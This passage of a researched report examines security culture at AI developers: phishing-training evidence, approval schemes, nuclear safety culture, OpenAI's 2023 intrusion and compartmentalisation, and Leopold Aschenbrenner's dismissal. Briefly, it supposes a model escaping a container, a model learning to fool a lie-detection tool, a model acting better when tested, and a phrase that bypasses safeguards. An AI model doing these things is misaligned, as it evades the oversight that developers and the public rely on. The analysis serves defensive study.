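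*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) concluded that annual security courses and training given after a failed phishing test both offer limited value. The study covered ten simulated phishing campaigns, run over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports that training reduced phishing rates by 1.7%, a small effect whether the figure means percentage points or a relative reduction.

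The content of the email mattered much more. According to HR Dive, 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. A company's low click rate may therefore only mean that its test emails were uninteresting. The researchers advised organisations to concentrate on technical measures, including two-factor authentication and password managers that only work on the correct website. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* discloses that Google was among their funders, though the Swiss trial supports the same advice.

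The objection is right about phishing for passwords, and a company should buy login keys before it buys more training. But a key protects only the login. Three of the eight emails in the Swiss trial carried attachments, and a key doesn't stop an employee from running a malicious program hidden in one. It also does little good if the help desk resets an account for any caller who sounds upset and in a hurry. Even the protection a key does offer depends on leaders who require everyone to use it and refuse the exceptions that busy people ask for, and Google's result partly reflects this kind of enforcement.

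The trials also don't show that culture is unimportant. They tested courses and web pages, which are only one way of trying to change it. They mostly measured whether people clicked, though what people do in the next few minutes may matter more.

### Fewer clicks or faster reports

If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 people and each clicks with probability *p*, the chance that nobody clicks is (1 − *p*)^1000.

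| Chance that each person clicks | Expected number of clicks | Chance that nobody clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.37 |

Training that halved the click rate from 2% to 1% would be a remarkable success by the standards of these trials, but the attacker would still be practically certain of getting a click. Even at a rate of 0.1%, someone would click in nearly two out of three phishing campaigns.

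The calculation assumes that people click independently, but a clever email raises everyone's chance of clicking at once. Suppose half of all phishing emails fool nobody and the other half fool 2% of people. The average click rate is still 1%, but the chance that nobody clicks on a given email is about one in two instead of 0.00004. Those odds are much better than the table's, but a company that receives such emails every week would still get a click before long.

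Click rates matter more when the attacker can write to only a few people. If just 20 employees can reach the model weights, lowering their click rate from 2% to 0.1% raises the chance that none of them clicks from 67% to 98%. Keeping the list of authorised people short would by itself provide much of this benefit.

When a phishing email goes to many people, their number also helps the defender, who needs only one of them to report it. Participants in the Swiss trial reported about 9% of the fake emails, and roughly a tenth of these reports arrived within five minutes. If 1,000 people received the same email and behaved independently at those rates, the security team could expect about nine reports in the first five minutes, and the chance of getting none would be around one in 10,000. The team could then delete the email from the remaining inboxes and reset the passwords of anyone who had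 already entered them. For this kind of attack, fast reporting matters more than a lower click rate if the team acts faster than the attacker.

Reporting suspicious emails requires both a technical control and a habit. The Swiss company gave its staff a reporting button in their email program, and Lain and colleagues found that people kept using it throughout the 15 months. Employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more. Software sorted most of the reports, so staff had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day. However, only 6% of people who had fallen for an email and seen no training page reported it immediately, so most early warnings have to come from colleagues who weren't fooled.

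The researchers were unsure whether their results apply to companies full of software engineers. Engineers might do better, since employees who regularly used computers for varied office or technical work reported 22% of the fake emails, compared with about 10% for those who rarely used a computer and about 8% for those who mostly used one specialised program.

### A two-question test for breaches

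After a breach, it is easy to blame everything on culture, or to find one faulty device and stop investigating. Two questions help to sort such cases, including those at AI developers. The questions are this report's own, not an established method.

1. Did a suitable control exist and go unused?
2. Had anyone warned the leaders that a suitable control was missing?

A control counts as "unused" if people bypassed it, ignored it or left it broken. Culture probably contributed in those cases, though a control that makes ordinary work impossible is also badly designed. If leaders knew the control was missing, the breach probably reflects their priorities, unless they had examined the warning and had good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

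A breach is weak evidence about culture if no suitable control existed and nobody had warned of the gap. For example, the attacker may have used a software flaw that no defender had discovered. But an investigator should ask why nobody warned of the gap, since employees may have noticed it and been afraid to mention it.

At Y-12, the silenced alarm and the stationary camera, which had been broken for half a year, are easy to classify as controls that existed but went unused. The barrier that planners dropped during construction is harder to classify, because officials still disagreed after the break-in about whether the building had needed it.

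The question about warnings also requires judgement, because in a large organisation somebody has warned about nearly everything. A warning should count only if it identified the missing control and reached a person who could have provided it. Y-12's daily equipment lists are a borderline case. They went to the right people, but a manager could read a long list of faults every morning without learning which ones would let an intruder reach the uranium.

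## The argument that security culture is part of AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Writers on AI safety first wrote about security because they worried about who would end up with the most capable models, and they wrote less about the habits of the people guarding those models.

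### How the idea developed

In 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser wrote about information security careers as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks. In 2022 Ladish and Heim followed this up with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which focused on developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They argued that if a careful company came close to building AGI, a less careful group could hack the company and catch up, and the careful company would then feel more pressure to hurry.

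Much of Ladish and Heim's post is about how hard AI systems are to secure. The GPT-3 paper, for instance, had 31 authors, and Ladish and Heim pointed out that each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. They also called people the usual weak point and recommended training and background checks. They hoped that contact between security specialists and AI researchers would "improve the security culture of AI organizations", though they did not define the term.

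Ladish and Heim, drawing on essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought AI researchers would need a security mindset even where no thief was involved. Engineers usually ask how to make something work, while a person with a security mindset asks how an opponent could make it fail, and does not assume it is safe just because no attack comes to mind. Suppose researchers suspect that a model that writes code could be dangerous, so they run it in a container, a common way of separating a program from the rest of a computer. Anyone who considers that sufficient lacks a security mindset, because the model might find a way out. Similarly, if a tool reveals that a model is saying things it internally represents as false, training the model until the tool stops detecting false statements might teach it to fool the tool instead of making it honest.

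A security culture requires colleagues to share the security mindset that one engineer can have on her own, and it also includes routine habits such as reporting a lost badge.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applied the security mindset to whole organisations and discussed it alongside safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation treats the risk of accidents and unintended harm. It said AI companies should also worry about seemingly harmless errors. For example, researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed a plus or minus sign while tidying up code, so training rewarded a model for the opposite of what they wanted. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight before anyone stopped it. The paper also recommended outside security audits and careful screening of job applicants, but as separate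 measures rather than as part of a security culture.

In the same year, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts whether companies trying to build AGI should adopt each of 50 practices. Fifty-one replied, about half of them from the companies themselves. The researchers grouped six of the practices under information security. The table adds background checks, which they listed separately:

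| Practice | Agreed | Agreed strongly | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan for responding to security incidents | 97.4% | 79.5% | 39 |
| Protection against espionage | 97.4% | 71.1% | 38 |
| Sharing security information across the industry | 92.1% | 52.6% | 38 |
| "Military-grade" security, eventually as good as an intelligence agency's | 88.2% | 58.8% | 51 |
| Dual control (the two-person rule) | 84.2% | 52.6% | 38 |
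| Background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees | 81.6% | 50.0% | 38 |
| Security standards | 78.4% | 60.8% | 51 |

Agreement was high for nearly every practice in the survey. It averaged 85.2% across all 50, compared with about 88% for these seven. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had described the practices in abstract terms. Respondents could favour protection against espionage, for example, without saying how many weeks of research they would give up for it. The researchers, who included Heim, also chose whom to invite, so the survey is not fully independent of the 2022 post. None of the 50 practices was about security culture as such, though one respondent suggested adding a culture of internal criticism and wanted companies to check whether they were succeeding in building it.

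### Four premises

None of these authors set out the case for security culture step by step, but it can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. A stolen or sabotaged model can escape the safeguards its developer built.
2. Technical controls cannot prevent this alone.
3. Shared habits materially change the odds.
4. Leaders can deliberately improve those habits.

If all four claims are true, improving security culture makes AI safer. If the first is false, security mainly protects the company's business. If the second or third is false, the money is better spent on equipment. If the fourth is false, leaders cannot reduce the risk that culture poses.

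### What a theft adds when similar models are free

Few people dispute that theft removes safeguards. RAND wrote in 2024 that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". But critics can dispute how much this matters when anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a criminal can remove the safety training without stealing anything.

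Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap may have widened slightly, though these figures are rough. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, in April 2026. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, but the uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159.

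Newer models may have strengthened the objection. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Still, four months can be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give the makers of important programs early access so they can fix many of the flaws before criminals have a comparable model. A theft would remove that head start, perhaps without anybody noticing. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, defenders at least know what they are facing.

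A stolen model may also put the thief more than four months ahead of open models. Epoch scores models that outsiders can use, but a thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased model or a helpful-only version without safeguards. The index also measures general capability, so an open model that is four months behind on average could be much further behind in a specific dangerous capability.

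The lag may depend on security. Epoch AI asked, in a newsletter listed on its *Open-weight models* page, whether open-model companies could keep up with the frontier through methods such as distillation. If they do so partly by training on closed models' answers, better protection against hostile distillation would lengthen the lag.

These points have little bearing on the risk of sabotage. A free alternative doesn't help customers who rely on a model that someone has secretly altered. OpenAI's reversed sign was an accident with obvious results, but a saboteur could deliberately make an equally small change with less obvious effects.

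The first premise therefore holds best for a developer's newest models and for sabotage of any model that people use. It is weak for the theft of old models. Once a free model is just as capable in every dangerous respect, stealing its closed equivalent adds little danger, and a developer worried about safety could reasonably spend less on guarding it.

### Could isolation make habits unnecessary?

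Technical controls have stopped some attacks that staff training could not, but they can't stop an employee from describing an idea over dinner. Model weights are easier to confine than ideas, and a company that isolated its weights well enough might rely very little on its staff to protect them.

A reader who had worked at two of the largest technology companies described such a system in a comment on Ladish and Heim's post. The company would design, manufacture and operate its own hardware, write its own software, and prove mathematically that the software works as intended. No individual would have full control of any machine. Automated systems would run everything, and any change would need approval from M out of N people, where M is larger than the greatest number of spies the company expects among them.

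Suppose the company plans for two spies. It must require three approvals, so that the spies can't make a change by themselves. It also needs at least five approvers, because the three honest ones must be able to act when the spies refuse. In general, a company that plans for *k* spies must require *k* + 1 approvals and have at least 2*k* + 1 approvers.

This protection still depends on approvers' habit of reading requests before they approve them. The two spies already provide two of the three approvals, so they need only one honest colleague to approve a request without reading it. If each of the three honest approvers does this independently 10% of the time, a malicious change gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If they each do it 1% of the time, the probability is about 3%. These figures are too low if approvers skip the reading more often because two colleagues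 have already signed.

The commenter admitted that the design would take a lot of time, money and bureaucracy, and that neither of the two companies had gone that far. Both relied on the chip makers AMD and Intel not being compromised. An AI developer would also find complete isolation less practical for a model in use than for one in storage, because its researchers need to experiment on the models and its customers expect answers over the internet.

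The objection does reduce how much depends on culture. With good isolation, the security of the weights depends on the habits of perhaps a few dozen people instead of several thousand, and a company can select and supervise that smaller group much more carefully. Isolation would do less to protect algorithmic insights, which RAND considers far harder to contain, so the second premise is stronger for insights than for weights.

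### How much do shared habits matter?

Nobody has measured how much a better security culture lowers an AI developer's risk of a serious breach, and the statistical evidence from other organisations is limited.

Ladish and Heim relied on individual cases. In 2020 attackers manipulated a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials, then used the company's internal tools to take over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others. Ladish and Heim thought that more effort and good security practices could have prevented this attack and the Lapsus$ theft from Nvidia, or at least made them much more expensive. That is plausible, but they looked only at companies that had been hacked, so their cases don't show whether having careful employees makes a hack less likely. Better login technology might also have stopped the Twitter attack without any change in employees' habits.

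In another of their cases, however, vigilance would not have helped. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, could take full control of an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. Habits probably matter most against attackers who depend on deceiving people, and less against those who can pay millions of dollars for an unknown software flaw.

Research on related subjects does not fill the gap. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper about what AI developers could learn from past disasters, reviewed work on diverse teams and on psychological safety (being able to raise concerns and admit mistakes without fear). It noted that this research has measured productivity and profit more often than safety.

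There is better evidence that particular habits affect security than that culture as a whole does. In the Swiss phishing trial, employees reported enough fake emails, quickly enough, to give a large company warning within minutes. Bad habits can also make a good control worthless. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, said the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros before 1977. If he was right, the locks gave almost no protection even though they worked perfectly.

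Such examples show that habits can change the odds, but not by how much. Even a small effect would justify habits that take little effort, such as thanking people who report mistakes. But strict compartmentalisation can slow down a whole research programme, and a company should want better evidence before it accepts that delay for the sake of security culture.

### Can leaders improve a culture on purpose?

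Even people who favour a security culture at AI developers doubt that it is easy to build. Ladish and Heim called the security mindset "hard to learn and harder to teach". Hendrycks and colleagues feared that AI companies might inherit their norms from universities, where researchers must publish, or from start-ups that prize speed, and that these norms would be hard to change later.

Kroll and colleagues have a deeper objection. They argue that AI developers focus too much on improving and testing individual components, when accidents often result from how components, people and incentives interact. They also warn against treating culture as another component. They credit the scholar Susan Silbey with identifying engineers' tendency to make this mistake and think of culture as something they can install, like an operating system. In their view, the elements of a safety culture are not "deployable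 artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". They were writing about safety, but the warning applies to security culture for the same reasons.

One of their examples is the official critic, someone a company appoints to challenge its plans. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the rest of the group knows the dissent isn't sincere. A critic without independence or influence can make matters worse by giving the appearance of scrutiny. A security team that management consults before every launch but always overrules would have the same lack of influence, and could do the same harm.

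Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, but it then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss. Its depositors panicked and withdrew their money, and the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues blame incentives to seek short-term profit and a culture that rejected bad news.

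How much leaders can do about bad security habits depends partly on what causes them. Hendrycks and colleagues cited the Chernobyl nuclear disaster as proof that organisations can fail without much outside pressure. Kroll and colleagues describe heavy pressure at Chernobyl. The Soviet leadership wanted nuclear plants built faster, and the safety test on the night of the accident was running hours late because nearby factories needed power to meet their quarterly quotas. If Kroll and colleagues are right about the role of pressure, an AI company will not improve habits just by asking for better ones while it keeps the same launch dates and bonuses.

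Kroll and colleagues still think leaders have some influence. They accept that some team training can substantially improve safety by helping junior people speak up against senior ones. But a junior pilot's objection only counts if the airline has already decided it would rather lose money on a delay than risk a crash.

The argument's most useful example comes from the software industry. In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, a team agrees in advance how much failure is acceptable. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, an allowance called the error budget. When a team has used it up, it delays new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards.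 Engineers no longer have to win the same argument before every launch, and people eventually come to see delays as normal.

A frontier AI developer could make a similar commitment about security, for example to postpone a launch until the security team has accounted for any unexplained copy of the weights. The comparison is imperfect because an outage is easy to measure and immediately costs the company money, while a theft may remain secret for years and most of the harm could fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues expect companies to bind themselves when it serves their longer-term business interests, and think outside forces such as regulation must bind them when it doesn't.

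The fourth premise therefore needs rewording. Leaders can't create a security culture directly, but they can change what the company rewards, who may stop a launch, and how it treats people who bring bad news. They also influence who works there, since sought-after AI experts can leave a company they think doesn't take safety seriously. These changes may lead to better habits, though probably slowly, and leaders have to check whether habits have improved. Microsoft has tried to make this kind of change across the whole company.

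### Public safety or private advantage

Some of what developers call security may protect their profits, or their country's lead, more than it protects the public. Governments often describe the problem in those terms. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, addressed a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". That title describes a loss to American industry rather than a danger to the public.

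This criticism applies best to algorithmic insights. Learning one helps a competitor but does not remove the safeguards from any existing model. Some secrets, such as a better way to detect that a model is misbehaving, would do more good if they spread.

The criticism fits model weights less well. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that thieves could make money by selling access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia lacks the computing hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model was unreleased and unusually good value, he expects the developer would release it and undercut the thief. He also thinks weights reveal little about how to do AI research beyond the model's architecture, with exceptions such as models that keep learning while in use. If he is right, a competitor has less reason to steal weights than someone who wants to use the model for something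 its developer would forbid, so protecting weights is mainly a matter of safety.

Protecting test environments and helpful-only models also mainly serves public safety, because stealing or altering them could help someone misuse a model or hide how dangerous it is. Protecting source code serves both public safety and the developer's commercial interests, because the code contains safeguards as well as commercially valuable methods.

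Even protecting insights can serve safety as well as commercial interests. Ladish and Heim worried that stolen knowledge would help reckless developers catch up, which would be a safety problem whether or not it also cost someone money. Anyone who believes that one country will handle advanced AI more carefully than another will also count that country's lead as a safety benefit. But the claim that one party is more careful needs its own evidence, and a company has an obvious interest in believing it about itself. A company's spending may be a better guide to its motives than its statements. If it guards its training methods more closely than its helpful-only models, it is probably more concerned about competitors than about safety.

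## Security culture and safety culture: shared habits and the conflict over secrecy

A developer's secrecy can do harm even when its only purpose is to protect the public, because people often prevent accidents by telling one another what went wrong. A good safety culture encourages these conversations, which a security culture often discourages.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" became common after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986. INSAG, a group of experts that advises the IAEA on nuclear safety, reviewed the accident that year and put most of the blame on the plant's operators. It published a report called *Safety Culture* in 1991. A later revision of the accident review gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

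INSAG later addressed the relationship between accidents and attacks in the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), known as INSAG-24. The report defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance", and it defines nuclear security culture the same way, with security in place of safety. Taken literally, these definitions give a plant with both cultures two overriding priorities. Like the IAEA's guide on nuclear security culture, INSAG would settle conflicts by overall risk, and it wants a single management structure for both so that someone has the authority to decide.

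Security culture and safety culture share many habits. Both need a questioning attitude, the habit of checking whether something odd has a harmless explanation. The Y-12 officer who silenced an alarm without looking outside lacked it, as would a reactor operator who silenced a fire alarm without checking for a fire. Both also need leaders who listen, because the person who notices a problem rarely has the authority to shut down a reactor or postpone a launch.

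Sometimes one measure serves both safety and security. A nuclear plant's containment building keeps radioactive material in after an accident and keeps attackers out. At an AI developer, a colleague who reviews a change to the training code might catch a reversed sign, whether the author mistyped it or meant to sabotage the model.

### An opponent who adapts

Safety specialists at a nuclear plant worry about unintended events such as earthquakes, broken pipes, power cuts and people following the wrong procedure. Security specialists worry about people who study the plant's protection and try to get around it.

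Probabilities are less useful for assessing sabotage than for assessing accidents. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But a saboteur who has read the plant's manual will try to disable both, so the figure doesn't measure the risk from him. This helps explain why, as the IAEA report observes, security specialists usually assess risks without probabilities. The second pump is still useful against the saboteur because he has to reach two targets instead of one.

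The same applies to a model's safeguards. If they fail on one request in a million, most users will never run into the failure by chance. But an attacker who finds one such request can send it as often as they like and post it online.

Security measures can also get in the way during an emergency. INSAG's example is a barrier that slows down the fire brigade as well as attackers. An AI developer could make a similar mistake with the two-person rule. When a reversed sign in OpenAI's code led a model to produce offensive text overnight, one person who was awake could have stopped the training. If the company had required two people to stop it, the training might have gone on even longer. A better rule would require two people to copy the weights or change the code, but let any one of them stop a training run. A malicious employee could then waste some computing time by stopping runs, but that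 seems an acceptable risk.

### Who learns about a failure

The hardest conflict is over sharing information. If one nuclear plant finds a fault in a common type of valve and tells the others, they can check their own valves before one fails. Safety specialists therefore share such findings widely. Security specialists tell only a small group, because a description of a weakness can guide an attacker and news of one attack can inspire another. The two groups also often have different backgrounds, as many security staff come from the military or the police.

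INSAG allows exceptions for a plant that needs to tell the public something general about its security, or to withhold a safety study that a terrorist could use to cause serious damage. In 2023 the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* went further and recommended one integrated culture instead of two. It also suggested that safety and security experts train each other and that more non-sensitive information be made available. These changes might stop people from following their own profession's rule without thinking about the other's. The conflict would remain, because a detailed account of a weakness can help both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it.

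AI developers that use similar training methods may produce models with similar flaws, so a warning from one company could help all of them. But they are also competitors, and the company that gives the warning may worry that the others will use the warning to win customers.

### A dangerous flaw in an unreleased model

Suppose a researcher is testing a model three weeks before its release. She finds that adding a short, ordinary-looking phrase to a request bypasses the model's safeguards and gets it to explain how to break into a hospital's computers. The cause seems to be a training method that other developers also use. Someone guided by security culture and someone guided by safety culture would give her different advice about whom to tell.

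| Who might need to know | Safety culture alone | Security culture alone | A possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that can fix the model | Everything, immediately | Everything, if they are on the access list | Everything, immediately |
| The executive who decides on the release | Everything | That a serious flaw exists | A demonstration, without the phrase |
| The security team | Whatever they ask for | Everything, so they can check whether anyone has used the phrase | Everything, immediately |
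| Other researchers at the company | Everything, so they can test their own models | Nothing | The cause and a way to test for it |
| Other developers | The cause, as soon as possible | Nothing | The cause, through a trusted contact at each company |
| The public | A full account | Nothing | An account after developers have had time to fix the flaw |

The compromise is to share the flaw's cause, which researchers elsewhere mainly need, and withhold the phrase that triggers it, which attackers would most like to have. However, a skilled attacker who knows the cause might work out the phrase in an afternoon. In that case, the company can't warn others without taking a risk.

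Waiting until the flaw is fixed would reduce that risk, and software companies often do this before publishing details of a security hole. But if nobody knows how to fix a flaw in a model, the wait could last years while other developers release models with the same flaw. The company could set a date on which it must reconsider whether to publish.

If the manager responsible for the launch can declare the flaw too sensitive to discuss, she can use security as an excuse to avoid a delay. Somebody with no stake in the launch date should make that decision and write down the reasons.

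Other flaws call for much less secrecy. If the researcher had found that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, an attacker would gain little from knowing this, and other developers would want to know before trusting their own tests.

### The 2023 intrusion and OpenAI's closed projects

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Two unnamed people said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times story reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. A Reuters report that NDTV carried in autumn 2026 said the stolen details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had accessed only Slack messaging channels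 that were available to the whole company.

OpenAI's executives informed the board and told employees at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person without links to any foreign state, so they did not think the theft endangered national security. Telling employees was good for both safety and security, since it showed them that the threat was real. Not telling the FBI is harder to defend, because the FBI could have kept the matter confidential and was probably better able to judge who the hacker was.

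Compartmentalisation would have limited what the hacker could read. OpenAI later adopted a strict form of it, which its staff called "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times story from that July, says that only people "read in" to a project could see its information. The practice covered conversations as well as code and data, and OpenAI had already used it when developing its o1 model in 2024. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for access to sensitive labs, blocked internet connections by default and disconnected some systems from outside networks.

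A spokesperson told the Financial Times that OpenAI was investing heavily in security and privacy "as we seek to lead the industry". According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the company said it was not responding to any specific breach. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* summarises the account of people close to OpenAI, who said the company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had used distillation to imitate its models.

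Tenting does little to stop distillation, because a company can collect ChatGPT's answers without seeing any internal document. It is more useful against phishing. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer support emails to OpenAI's staff. If such a group takes over an employee's account, it will learn less at a company where each employee knows less.

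The restrictions reportedly slowed work and made collaboration between teams more difficult. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times, but also said that people were gradually getting access to what they needed. SiliconANGLE, City AM and OODA Loop all rely on that one story, which does not quantify the delay.

As a simplified example, suppose a company has 1,000 researchers on 20 projects, with 50 on each. If everything is open, a thief who takes over one researcher's account can read about all 20 projects, but tenting reduces this to one. It also reduces the number of pairs of researchers who may discuss their work from 499,500 to 24,500. Most of the excluded pairs would have had little to discuss, but the researcher who found the dangerous phrase might have had a colleague on another project who solved the same problem last year, and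 now neither can find out. The company could give a few safety reviewers access to every project, although this would make them especially attractive targets for spies.

OpenAI's compartments may also have had gaps. Five people told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in one repository, and that anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

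### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

The 2023 intrusion also features in a dispute about how OpenAI treated an employee who criticised its security. Leopold Aschenbrenner joined the company that year to work on superalignment, its project to control future AI systems much smarter than people. In an internal memo titled, according to Reuters, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", he warned that China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology.

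Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that leadership was very unhappy about this, and human resources gave him an official warning. He said someone from human resources also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist.

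OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and told employees he had leaked information. By his account, the leak was a document of ideas about how to prepare for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said employees did this all the time, and he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because the company had already announced a four-year planning horizon for superalignment.

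OpenAI also objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders, and said he had not been forthcoming during its investigation. He attributed the latter to not remembering at first whom he had sent the document to. He recalled a lawyer asking whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

The two sides disagree most about the memo. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that his earlier warning over the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also disagreed with his description of OpenAI's security, including the 2023 intrusion, which she said the company had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined.

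If she is right, the intrusion cannot be the incident that Aschenbrenner says happened a few weeks after his memo. Yet the New York Times and Reuters both connect the memo to the intrusion. Aschenbrenner may have meant a second incident that was never made public, or someone may have the order of events wrong. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an earlier link pointed to the wrong incident, but the footnote doesn't identify the right one.

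Both accounts of the dismissal could be partly true. OpenAI might have fired Aschenbrenner over the document and treated his earlier warning as a reason not to be lenient. The warning and any notes from the dismissal meeting would help to settle this, but neither is public. Each side also has an interest in its own version, since OpenAI wants people to trust its security and Aschenbrenner has built a career on his warnings about AI. Two months after his dismissal, he published a widely read essay, *Situational Awareness*, and launched a hedge fund with the same name. The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025).

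Goldman found that former colleagues had mixed opinions of Aschenbrenner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, admired his readiness to take responsibility for a neglected idea, while others called him abrasive. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he could have been more diplomatic. Multiple researchers also described a party at which he allegedly told the head of another AI company how many specialised chips OpenAI had. Both men deny it, and the allegation played no part in his dismissal.

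The case could affect OpenAI's security culture even if the company's account is correct. Colleagues who believe Aschenbrenner may conclude that warning the board will count against them, and may keep quiet about weaknesses they notice. Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command, but added that the board needs such information to do its job. A written rule that any employee may take a security concern to the board would have removed the chain-of-command objection.

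### Confidentiality rules and whistleblowers

Aschenbrenner told Patel that when he left OpenAI, the company offered him equity worth nearly $1 million if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and that he refused. His equity had not yet vested, but news reports at the time said that other former employees had to sign such an agreement to keep their vested equity. After those reports, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would release most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

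A developer needs some confidentiality rules to keep former employees from revealing the training methods they remember. That need does not justify forbidding them to say that the company ignores its security team, because this disclosure would give an attacker little information and might lead someone to fix the problem.

In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for better whistleblower protection, and many said they feared retaliation, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Their statement, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

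Such a channel would let an employee reveal a secret to someone entitled to hear it. If managers ignored the researcher who found the dangerous phrase, she could take it to an independent expert instead of staying silent or going to a newspaper. The expert could test the phrase and press the company to act. Aviation has used confidential reporting for decades, and some laws now protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

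These channels have weaknesses. A report may achieve nothing if it goes to the executive it criticises. Sending it outside the company gives spies more people from whom they could steal the secret. Compartmentalisation also makes anonymity harder, because if only 50 people know about a flaw, their managers may be able to guess who reported it.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

The remark that Aschenbrenner attributes to human resources raises another possible harm of security. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, called it "totally absurd" to describe Aschenbrenner's warning as racist. A company can worry about a government's spies without suspecting everyone from that country, but the first can easily lead to the second. City AM reported concerns about xenophobia in the technology industry, where many employees are of Asian descent.

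The security concern is real, because a government can more easily threaten an employee whose family lives under its control. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in October 2026 reports that several Trump administration officials see Chinese nationals working at AI companies as a national security vulnerability and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for China.

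Excluding these employees would be very damaging, because China produces much of the world's top AI talent. It would also be illegal, since federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from rejecting people because of their nationality. In 2024, Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said, "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology", but acknowledged that this involved some risks.

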